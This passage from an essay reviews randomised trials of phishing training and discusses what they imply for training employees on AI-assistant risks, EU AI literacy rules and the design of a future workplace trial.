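*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) found that training could make employees more likely to fall for phishing. Over 15 months, a large company working with the ETH Zurich researchers sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half the employees, chosen at random, were shown a training page when they fell for an email, though they were free to ignore it. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half.

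One possible reason is false reassurance. In a questionnaire that 151 people completed, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from very few people.

The same trial also tested a technical measure, a short warning above the simulated emails. Employees who saw the warning took 998 dangerous actions, compared with 2,994 in an equally large group that did not. The company put these warnings only on its test emails, so some people may have learned that a warning meant a test. In normal use, warnings would also appear on harmless mail, and people might start to ignore them. Even so, the warnings reduced dangerous actions by two-thirds, so they could lose much of their effect and still work better than the training page.

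Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training given before a phishing email at an American financial technology firm. Employees watched videos and took a quiz, and about half of them also did interactive exercises. A small group had no training until after the trial. Each of the 12,511 people in the analysis then received one simulated phishing email.

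This design avoids two weaknesses of the UC San Diego trial, because the training reached people who hadn't clicked on anything and they couldn't close the page to avoid it. The training still had no significant effect.

| Trial | Employees | When training came | What counted as failure | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | After a click | Click | 13.8% | 12.0% |
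| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | After a dangerous action | Dangerous action | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | Before the email | Click | 9.8% | 10.5% |

The percentages are shares of the emails sent. The title of Rozema and Davis's paper is stronger than their data justify, because the untrained group had only 462 people. Their result is compatible with anything from about two fewer clicks per hundred emails to three or four more, so it can't rule out a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego.

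Training may also have helped with the most convincing ("hard") emails, where its effect was 9 to 10 percentage points more favourable than on easy ones. That would be valuable if it were confirmed, but probably only about 170 untrained people received a hard email, and Rozema and Davis had predicted the opposite pattern.

### The best case for phishing training

Many earlier studies found that phishing training works. Ho and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which volunteers got better at recognising phishing, and workplace studies in which people clicked less over time. In one of the experiments, participants spent 15 minutes on the lesson, which hardly anyone does when they have other work waiting. The workplace studies often had no untrained group, so people may have clicked less because the later emails were easier to recognise.

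A Korean study of 7,089 organisations deserves more attention because it measured security incidents instead of clicks on test emails, and AI training needs to be judged on incidents too. According to Ho and colleagues, organisations that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. However, an organisation that spends a lot on training probably also spends more on other defences, so this correlation doesn't show how much the training contributed.

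Lain and others found a small benefit from training in a later experiment, but emails that only warned people of consequences for failing future tests worked equally well. This suggests much of the benefit may come from reminding people that phishing exists.

The content of the lesson may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 19,341 university employees over 17 phishing tests. People who clicked in one test were more than twice as likely to click in the next as those who hadn't. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but after adjusting for these, a click and the lesson that followed still raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

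Lessons that appealed to emotion or mental shortcuts, or explicitly asked people to report suspicious emails, largely removed this extra risk. Lessons that marked the clues in the email slightly increased it. Everyone who clicked got a lesson, so Hydari and colleagues can compare lessons with each other but not with getting no lesson. Each test used only one lesson page, so all the conclusions about design rest on 17 pages.

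### How much of this applies to AI?

Results from phishing training probably overstate how much training would help against prompt injection. Employees can check the sender and link in a phishing email, but an injected instruction may be in a message they never open. If people often miss phishing emails they can inspect, there is little reason to expect them to do better with instructions they can't see.

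Phishing studies may understate how much training can reduce the pasting of confidential data into chatbots. At UC San Diego, the effect of a more tempting email easily outweighed the benefit of training, and criminals work hard to make their emails tempting. Usually nobody is trying to get an employee to paste a contract into the wrong chatbot, although deadline pressure can have a similar effect.

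A modest drop in pasting confidential documents into unapproved tools also helps more than a similar drop in phishing clicks, which hardly affects an attacker who needs only one person to click. Each document kept out of those tools is one leak fewer, whatever other employees do, so cutting pasting by a tenth would prevent roughly a tenth of the leaks it causes.

People use unapproved tools because they are convenient, and training doesn't change that. Employees can learn from a course that personal accounts are forbidden, but the company's assistant will be no better afterwards. The 22% in the TELUS survey had a company assistant and still used their own accounts. Training would probably help most with people who don't know the rule, and least with those who know it but are in a hurry.

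Decisions about permissions fall somewhere in between. Employees rarely have to decide whether to connect a mailbox, so they have time to think, but the consequences are hard to picture and they may get no feedback for months. Employers can also restrict these decisions more easily than the others, and preventing employees from granting access to the payroll system is safer than training them and letting them decide.

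### Reasons to train people anyway

One reason to train staff, even if the training prevents few mistakes, is that it can help a company hear about problems sooner. At the company in the ETH Zurich trial, about 10% of reports of simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes, and 30–40% within half an hour. Over five months, employees' reports of real attacks led the company to identify 252 phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. An automated check dealt with most reports, leaving about 1.5 emails a day for the IT department.

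Fast reports could be just as useful with AI assistants, because colleagues' assistants tend to share the same weaknesses, but employees can report only what they notice. Reporting is more promising for employees' own mistakes, such as pasting a file of passwords into a chatbot, because the company can change the passwords if it finds out in time.

It is less clear that training makes people report suspicious emails. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, 9.7% of trained employees and 8.9% of untrained ones reported the email, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lain and colleagues gave everyone a reporting button, and people went on to report more after the company told them they had correctly reported a malicious email. A reporting button and prompt thanks may well increase reporting more than another training video would.

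Training could also teach habits that make the software work better, such as stating an agent's limits in the request ("only change files in this folder"). Stating limits made Claude Code's classifier much more accurate. Employees could learn to do this in a few minutes, but no study has tested whether they would still do it after a month.

The case for spending on training is strongest for the people who configure assistants for everyone else. An administrator who learns to hide the payroll site from the assistant or turn off its outgoing mail protects every user, even against some zero-click attacks. The same training time spent on an ordinary employee protects at most that employee's own work.

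### What the EU requires

Employers in the European Union also have a legal reason to teach staff about AI. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required organisations that supplied or used AI systems to "ensure a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, according to the European Commission's *AI talent skills and literacy*. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm.

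That wording is out of date. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation from the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, softened the duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", according to the text in *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. They no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

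The duty concerns what an employer provides, so a company could meet it with a course that prevents no incidents. A certificate of completion is evidence for a regulator, but it is little help to a security team deciding whether to leave a connector switched on.

### A trial that would answer the question

A large employer could find out whether training works by assigning teams at random to one of four groups:

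| | No extra technical controls | Extra technical controls |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra training** | Comparison group | Controls only |
| **Extra training** | Training only | Both |

The employer should assign whole teams to the four groups, because colleagues share advice and connectors, and a trained person could easily influence an untrained one. The technical controls might block files marked confidential from going to unapproved tools, offer an approved tool instead, and keep every new connector read-only until an administrator approves more access. With all four groups, the employer could see whether training adds anything once those controls are in place, which is what most security teams need to decide.

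The main outcomes should come from logs. The company would count transfers of confidential data to unapproved tools and grants of access broader than the job needs. Someone who doesn't know which group the employee is in would judge each case. The company would also have to count attempted transfers, because successful training should reduce attempts, while a block can stop a transfer without reducing them. The main outcomes should exclude zero-click attacks, which the employee's training can't affect.

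Staff who learn that the company monitors chatbots may switch to their own phones, which company logs don't cover, so training could appear to have worked when it hadn't. If logged transfers to unapproved tools fall but use of the approved tool doesn't rise, some of the work may have moved to personal devices. An anonymous questionnaire could help to check this.

The trial would need thousands of employees. Suppose that 20% of untrained employees send confidential data to an unapproved tool during the trial, which is close to the 22% in Grosse and Ebert's survey who reported sharing sensitive information at work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, the company would need about 900 people per group if they behaved independently. But members of a team tend to behave alike, so each extra person from the same team adds less information. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05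 between members, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 1,300 per group, or 5,200 in all.

A trial would need about 12,000 people per group to detect a fall as small as the 1.7 percentage points in the UC San Diego trial. Few employers are that large, but several could pool their results. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), 56 firms randomly allocated Copilot licences among more than 6,000 workers, kept to the allocation for at least six months and measured the results from records Microsoft already collected. A security trial could be organised in much the same way, though it would need more sensitive records.

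Six months would be a sensible minimum follow-up period here too. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on security quizzes had returned to their original level four or five months after training, so a test in the following week would overstate the course's lasting effect. The company should also measure behaviour before the training starts. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing study, did this by sending its first simulated emails before any compulsory training.

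For reporting the trial, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends the standard for randomised trials, which requires researchers to state how many people they assigned and analysed, and why any dropped out. The safest analysis keeps everyone in the group they started in, including those who never opened the course. Leaving them out would remove many of the least attentive employees from the trained groups but not from the others, making the training look more effective than it was.

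An employer in the EU couldn't leave a quarter of its staff without any training, because the literacy duty covers them too. It could give everyone the same basic course, randomly choose which teams get additional security training, and offer that training to the remaining teams at the end.
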